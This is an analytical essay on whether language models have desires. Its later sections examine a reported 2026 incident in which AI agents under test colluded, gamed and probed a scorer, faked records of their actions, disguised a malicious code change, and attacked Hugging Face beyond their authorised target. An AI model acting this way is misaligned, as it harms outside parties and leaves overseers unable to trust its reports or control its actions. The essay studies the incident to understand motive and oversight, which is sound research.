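In *What are large language models doing?*, Keith Frankish (2024) attributes a great many beliefs but only one desire to chat assistants. He deliberately adopts Dennett's generous standard, under which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior.

In an informal test, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and it recommended the town to an imaginary Balzac fan who wanted to see where he had married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted the general content of these replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, though, it said that he had married in Paris.

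Desires are harder to attribute. On Dennett's method, an interpreter starts by attributing the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People inform, warn and advise one another because they are social animals who depend on cooperation. Frankish can't see what need of its own an assistant would meet by informing anybody.

Frankish bases his solution on chess computers. A chess computer makes rational moves but doesn't play for company or excitement, so the simplest description is that it just wants to play chess. He proposes that an assistant similarly wants to play "the chat game". In this one-player game, the player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Assistants are therefore "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with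 plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. When the assistant picks the poem, it is making a suitable move in the game, not expressing a desire about poems.

One could describe human conversation as a chat game too. Frankish replies that people's talk is connected to much other behaviour, which a desire to chat wouldn't predict. That was a good reply in 2024, but it now helps his opponents, because many language models also edit files, run programs and search the web. A desire to produce suitable replies doesn't predict well what such an agent will do when its program fails a test. Frankish could extend the game to cover these actions, so that the agent wants to complete whatever task its user sets, but it would then have desires about files and programs as well as about conversation.

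Another problem with his argument from needs is that he accepts that a chess computer wants to play chess, even though it has no needs either. If design or training can produce one desire without a need, it could presumably produce others.

### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 thinking of a chat assistant as playing a character. A reader can predict what a character in a novel will do from the character's beliefs and desires without thinking that the character exists, and a user can treat the assistant the same way. The researchers offered this as a useful way of thinking and made no strong claim about whether the system has any mental states. Shevlin also considers a stronger version, "mere roleplay", in which the system has none.

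Role play explains Claudius's blazer well. But Shevlin objects that every ordinary role has a performer with a mind behind it. An improvised character sounds angry because the actor intends it to. If nothing in the assistant has beliefs or intentions, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well.

One possible answer is that coherent results don't always need an author. In the Surrealists' game of "exquisite corpse", each player adds to a drawing or text after seeing only a fragment of what came before, and the result usually makes some sense even though nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early language models, which switched unpredictably between voices. He finds it less convincing for assistants that take in new information, cooperate with other agents, and have been trained by companies to keep a steady character.

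Shevlin's objection shows that something must track the conversation and work out what the character would say next, but it doesn't show that whatever does this shares the character's desires. An actor who plays a miser has to know how misers behave, but she may be generous herself. So a defender of role play can accept that the assistant has some beliefs, such as beliefs about what the user has asked, and still deny that it prefers the poem. This position is close to Frankish's.

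### Whether the usual sceptical arguments work

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin et al., 2025) examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models.

The first argument relies on odd failures. In a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. The surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son", and the expected solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave the same solution to a version in which the mother dies instead of the father. This doesn't show that they never reasoned about the riddle, because people who can reason also sometimes give a familiar answer when a question sounds familiar. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

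The second argument is that the model only predicts text, so we don't seem to need beliefs to explain what causes its output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Explanations at different levels often don't compete. Neuroscientists can describe the nerve cells that make a woman reach for a glass, and it can still be true that she reaches for it because she is thirsty. The explanation without beliefs also gives us little idea what the model will write, since "it predicts the next word" fits any answer. If we explain its answers by the belief about Berdychiv, we can expect particular ones.

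Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the causal argument is stronger against consciousness. Training on people's descriptions of their feelings plausibly explains why a model would describe feelings, whether or not it has any. This is a problem for the poem example, because a statement of preference is more like a report of a feeling than like the remarks about Balzac. Training on people's talk about their likes and dislikes could also explain it. The defence of belief therefore doesn't automatically extend to desire, although Grzankowski and colleagues treat the two together.

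According to "modest inflationism", it is legitimate to say that a model has beliefs or desires if it meets the conditions of some plausible and undemanding theory of those states. One such theory is Fodor's, which doesn't require experience. Modest inflationists urge more caution about consciousness, which many theorists think requires a highly integrated mind.

One objection is that if the undemanding theory is false, meeting its conditions seems to prove nothing, and if "belief" just means whatever the theory describes, the claim is trivial. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such a theory can identify a real but simple kind of mental state even if human belief involves more. Shevlin similarly suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how much a state responds to evidence and how widely it is used in reasoning. Some human states fall short on these dimensions.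 People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into the rest of their thinking, for example by explaining who made the switch and why.

In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. They accept that the intentional stance is useful, but say that adopting it implies nothing about what the system is really like. This fits what Dennett wrote in 1971 better than his later view that successful predictions pick out real patterns. Freire and colleagues want independent evidence of agency, and the features they consider relevant include goals that the system generates for itself and participation in joint activities.

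The two teams mainly disagree about what to assume at the start. Grzankowski and colleagues trust the appearance of a mind unless there is reason to doubt it, while Freire and colleagues withhold judgement until something else supports it. This choice matters less for belief than for desire, because experiments on networks' inner states provide some of the independent support for belief that sceptics ask for, and there is much less such support for desire.

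### Evidence from games and coding agents

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of desire in what language models do. In response to the objection that a model can only produce text, they argue that a person who did nothing but type their whole life could still have beliefs and desires. Engineers have also connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could control a robotic arm to fetch a bag of crisps when a user asked for it.

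Their evidence from games comes from a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues. In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The version of ChatGPT that the study calls ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change in this way, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder after playing the proposer.

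Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But it is hard to say what either model wanted. A model might change its behaviour after switching roles because it wants money, fairness or approval, or because the earlier rounds are still in the text it is responding to. The result would be better evidence of a desire if the researchers had correctly predicted which offers would change by assuming the model had a particular goal.

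Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write programs, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy its user and believes that a certain file contains the error. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless list several complications:

- The user's instructions supply the agent's goal.
- The agents they describe start each session without any memory of earlier ones.
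- Training may produce only shallow tendencies, which different prompts can pull in different directions.

The first of these isn't very serious, since an employee who gets her goals from her manager still has them. The last is more serious, and is part of a general problem of instability. A small change in a question's wording can greatly change the model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one aim by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

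They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. The problem with the second reply is that if the model may be lying whenever its words don't fit, almost any conversation can count as an attempt to please. To test the idea, researchers would have to predict, before seeing its answer, what a model that wanted to please would say to each user.

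### Which thing has the belief

Anyone who says that the assistant prefers the poem should be able to say what "the assistant" refers to. Frankish rules out the model as an abstract design, because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes that the believer is a physical copy of the model running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for treating each chat session as a separate believer. "The assistant" could also refer to the character that the company has trained the model to play.

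*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where a chat assistant can hold information. The weights hold what the network learned in training, and they don't change while people use it. The context is the text the model is currently working from, including the conversation so far. Some products also store information for later conversations in an external memory.

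Suppose one user tells an assistant that a shop is open today, another user tells it in a separate conversation that the shop is closed, and it accepts both claims. If the network is the believer, it holds contradictory beliefs about the shop. There is no contradiction if each conversation has its own believer. So beliefs that an assistant picks up in a conversation seem to belong to that conversation. It is more natural to attribute the belief that Paris is the capital of France to the network, because the weights make that belief available in every conversation.

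The distinction also helps answer an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a believer must be able to change its mind when it meets strong evidence against a belief. A network with fixed weights seems unable to do this, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from what it reads during a conversation. On Helton's view, then, the states active in a conversation could be beliefs even if the information stored in the weights isn't.

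The assistant character is a better candidate for having desires than the network that produces it. If the assistant picks a poem over a spreadsheet in most conversations, but the same network picks the spreadsheet when told to be an accountant, the preference seems to belong to the usual character. On Lin's account, the later training that produces a helpful assistant changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which counts against seeing the character as a mask over a neutral network.

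But a character isn't an ordinary physical thing, because two different networks could play the same one. An interpretationist can accept this, since a character that reliably makes certain choices is a real pattern. A representationalist would want to find states in the network that are active when it plays the character and that cause those choices.

### How stable the preferences are

A preference that changes with the wording of the question is a poor candidate for a desire. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function, which places every outcome on one scale. It found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and it describes these as value systems that emerged without anyone programming them in.

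Coherence rules out preferences that go round in a circle, because no utility function can fit them. Suppose a model chooses between each pair of three jobs, a poem, a spreadsheet and a translation. There are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are circles, such as poem over spreadsheet, spreadsheet over translation and translation over poem. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a circle a quarter of the time. With ten jobs there are 120 ways to choose three, so random answers would produce about 30 circles. A model that produces only two or three is clearly not answering at random.

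A model that chooses consistently may still have no preference about the jobs. Suppose the researchers always list each pair in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first. It will never choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, and its choices will fit a utility function perfectly, although they reflect only the alphabet. Researchers can check for this by reversing the order, but averaging the results may then hide the problem. If a model picks writing a poem 90% of the time when it is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for poems even though the order affects the choice far more than the job does.

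Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the assumptions behind related research that uses surveys to find out which culture's values a language model shares. This research assumes that the results reflect the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture's point of view. Khan and colleagues found significant limitations in the method and called for systematic checks. They studied cultural values, not preferences between tasks, but anyone who asks an assistant about poems and spreadsheets also has to assume that the answer reflects more than the design of the question. Freire and colleagues likewise report that the values a model expresses can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

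These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, because a model's choices can be largely consistent when the questions all have the same form and still change when the form changes. Some instability is also compatible with having desires, since wording affects people's choices too.

The role-play view could still be right even if a model's preferences were perfectly stable. A novelist who knows Sherlock Holmes well could rank a hundred jobs by how much Holmes would like them, without wanting to do any of them herself. Similarly, a more capable model may just be better at keeping its character consistent. Researchers would need to look beyond the model's stated preferences to distinguish a desire from a well-played role.

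### Testing the preference for the poem

Researchers could let the assistant choose its next job from a list, then repeat the test in new conversations, varying the list's order and wording. They could make it do a dull extra task before it could have the poem. They could also adapt outcome devaluation by telling it, before it chose, that the poem's file was empty. They could give it different characters to play and look for the inner states behind its choices. The table applies each position's requirements to this case.

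| Position | Evidence for a desire to edit the poem | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | It says it would rather edit the poem, and this fits the rest of what it says | The remark doesn't fit the rest of the conversation |
| Frankish | It chooses the poem even when the aim of giving suitable replies would predict another choice | Its choice follows whatever reply would suit the user |
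| Role play | It steers towards poems whichever character it plays | The preference comes and goes with the character |
| Interpretationism | It finds various ways of getting to the poem, and changes of wording make little difference | Its choice depends mostly on order or wording |
| Representationalism | An inner state that represents editing the poem combines with its beliefs to cause the choice | Altering that state makes no difference to the choice |
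| Grzankowski and colleagues | It meets the conditions of a plausible, undemanding theory of desire | It fails those conditions, and no slip or distraction explains the failure |
| Freire and colleagues | There is evidence beyond human-like talk, such as goals that it generates for itself | The evidence consists only of human-like talk |

Suppose the assistant picks the poem four times out of five whatever order the options come in, accepts the dull task to get it, and stops choosing it after learning that the file is empty. An interpretationist would have good reason to say that the assistant wants to edit the poem. Frankish could reply that helpful assistants are supposed to choose useful work and avoid empty files, so the researchers would also need to test cases where the poem was the less helpful choice.

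Now suppose that the assistant switches to the spreadsheet when the researchers tell it to play an accountant who loves spreadsheets. This wouldn't show that its preference for the poem was only part of a character, as a defender of role play might argue, because a human actor playing the accountant would also pick the spreadsheet and might still prefer the poem herself. The assistant's choices when nobody had given it a role would be more informative, but they are difficult to observe because the company that trained it has already given it one.

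## Agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026: how investigators attributed a motive

Researchers can test whether an assistant prefers poems by offering it the same choice hundreds of times, but after a real incident, investigators usually have only the records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

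OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They judged, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Agents that avoided the answer

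Each agent's task in the test, called ExploitGym, was to break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. To prove it had succeeded, the agent had to hand in a "flag", a piece of data that the software protected. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

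An early explanation was that the agents wanted the answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and might not have considered this cheating. METR's investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were not an intended part of the task. They also found that two days before the attack, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had a way to get the answers.

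The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got their flags, so they didn't simply hand in the ones they had calculated. OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The agents' false belief explains why they called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, and why they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. An agent had a reason not to look if it expected the scorer to search its records for the first appearance of the flag, whereas an agent that only wanted the answer would have looked.

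### Counting the reasons

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
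| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons, so the table alone can't show which mattered more. The AI model also picked a main reason for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. If it misclassified 15 of those 60 agents, who really wanted solutions, the two motives would tie. It could equally have made mistakes in the other direction, since METR points out that an agent might want records of earlier attempts for something other than finding a solution. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

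Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. One that became an important coordinator wrote that old logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Another coordinator had a more specific idea, which was that Hugging Face's systems might also run the software the agents had to break into, in which case the agents could swap in an easier version. It sent agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is a little like the experiments in which rats stop pressing a lever that no longer produces food. But the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the coordinator may only have run out of time.

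The wish to pass their own tasks doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Some ran experiments on the scorer that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. One agent abandoned such an experiment after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Another, with a large budget left, went ahead after writing that its own prospects might already be "near zero". It had less to lose than its budget suggests, so its decision is weaker evidence of altruism.

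### How reliable the records are

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine testing, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

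In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the evidence by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

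The agents may have been more candid in their written reasoning than in their recorded actions. They put great effort into faking actions but seemed to make little effort to change their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suspects that this is a result of training, because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning. But earlier experiments, in which models justified answers they had already settled on, suggest that even candid reasoning can be incomplete.

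### What went wrong with the talking apes

Thirty quotations chosen from more than a thousand long transcripts can make a strong impression. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to name something new. But the researchers hadn't worked out how often an ape that signed a lot would produce a fitting pair by chance.

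The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that apes could learn language. When he systematically analysed recordings of his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a series of repeated requests for an orange. Nim might simply have learned that signing a lot brought treats sooner.

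*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, has repeated these mistakes. People often cite a story about GPT-4 hiring a worker online and pretending to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but they less often mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers told a model both to finish a task and to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. The paper suggests that a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

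Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case. Nobody invented a story to tempt the agents, and they were instructed to use only the specified flaw. The records are also unusually complete. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, they could trace 93 to the exact action that sent them.

The investigators had no control group, because they analysed only the agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They therefore can't tell how much difference an impossible task, a large budget or encouragement from other agents made. The encouragement may have worked like the prompts from Nim's trainers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have treated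 messages from other agents as instructions. The classification suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since only a quarter of the agents had an assignment or division of labour among their reasons.

Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that an anecdote is enough evidence when the worst case would be so bad. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which. This is a good reply when the question is about motive. But an anecdote can still show that something is possible, and the break-in by 700 agents shows that such agents will sometimes attack outsiders without a person telling them to. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that the comparison with apes is limited, because AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly.

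### Two unknowns at once

When a dog creeps towards a plate of food, an observer can assume that it wants the food and work out from its behaviour whether it thinks anyone is watching. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. With a language model, an observer often knows only the action. Inferring a language model's goal is harder than inferring the goal in CoinRun, where several goals fitted the same behaviour, because the model's beliefs are also uncertain.

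A model's beliefs may also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying so and was very hard to talk out of it. When they gave it a part in an implausible story, it nearly always dropped the part as soon as they asked. The researchers think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

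Several combinations of goal and belief could explain the attack on Hugging Face, but each predicts different evidence elsewhere in the records.

| Goal | Belief | What else one would expect | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass its own task | Hugging Face has the solutions | Agents that think their task is impossible lose interest | Some of these agents joined the attack |
| Pass its own task | The scorer checks how agents got the flag, and Hugging Face has clues about it | Agents avoid seeing the flag or try to fake their records | Some warned others about the flag, and at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering |
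| Help the other agents | They need information about the scorer | Agents risk failing their own tasks | Some did, often when they thought they had little to lose |
| Do what other agents ask | Their messages count as instructions | Agents join mainly when they are given a job | A quarter had an assignment or division of labour among their reasons |

The second row fits best, perhaps together with the third. Evidence about one action can't establish both a goal and a belief, but evidence about many different actions can rule out most combinations of the two. Smith and colleagues accept that agents that act as well as talk may give better evidence of what they believe, but warn that behaviour outside a controlled experiment also has more possible explanations.

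They also distinguish deception that works by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what someone else will think, like a bluff in poker. The agents' tampering looks more like a bluff, because they planned it around what they thought the scorer would read. But they didn't hide their written reasoning, as a careful bluffer would have, so some of the behaviour may have been a habit from training.

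One way to test the second row would be to tell new agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether they still attack. If they did, the row would be wrong or incomplete. The investigators couldn't run this test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Written reasoning is the best substitute available. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes plans to monitor models' written reasoning more closely. Smith and colleagues consider it sound evidence for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing it down. They expect it to become less reliable if future models can plan without writing or learn to hide their plans.

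### Intent without a theory of mind

A court might not need to know which row of the table is right. Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating intent as a functional standard for assigning responsibility, whatever the system's inner states. Under such a standard, a court could ask whether the agents organised their actions around getting into Hugging Face, kept trying when blocked, and had information that Hugging Face was off limits. METR's evidence supports answering yes to all three. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server".

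Criminal law also commonly distinguishes intent from motive. A student who breaks into an office to copy the exam answers and one who breaks in to read the marking scheme have different motives, but both intend to break in. Similarly, it makes little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. Courts already attribute intent to companies without finding a single mind behind it, so there is a precedent for doing the same with the agents.

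The standard leaves open who should pay. An agent has no money, so any compensation would have to come from a person or a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but acknowledges that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards. Even if the agents intended the break-in, the people who set up the test may be responsible for it.

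The motive matters much more for prediction. If the agents wanted answers, better protection for the answers might prevent another attack. If they were trying to satisfy an imaginary check, removing the impossible tasks and telling agents how the scorer works might help more. An interpretationist's standard is enough here, because it judges an attribution by how well it predicts what the agents would do after such a change.

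Someone may correctly predict that the agents will look for the scorer's code without being able to explain how they came to care about it. OpenAI had already seen agents using unauthorised message boards during training in May, but the investigators' agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose. Researchers would have to study the training to find out. A representationalist would also want to know which inner states caused the agents to join the attack.

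Moral praise and blame are harder still to assign. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it. But this was a single refusal and, as with Washoe's "water bird", nobody knows how often it would happen again. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, but the same agent had apparently found the login credentials for the attack. The agent that refused was also probably a copy of the same model as most of the attackers. If so, the difference between them came from their instructions, what they had read, or chance, and it is hard to see how one copy could deserve praise for its character while hundreds of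 others deserved blame for theirs.
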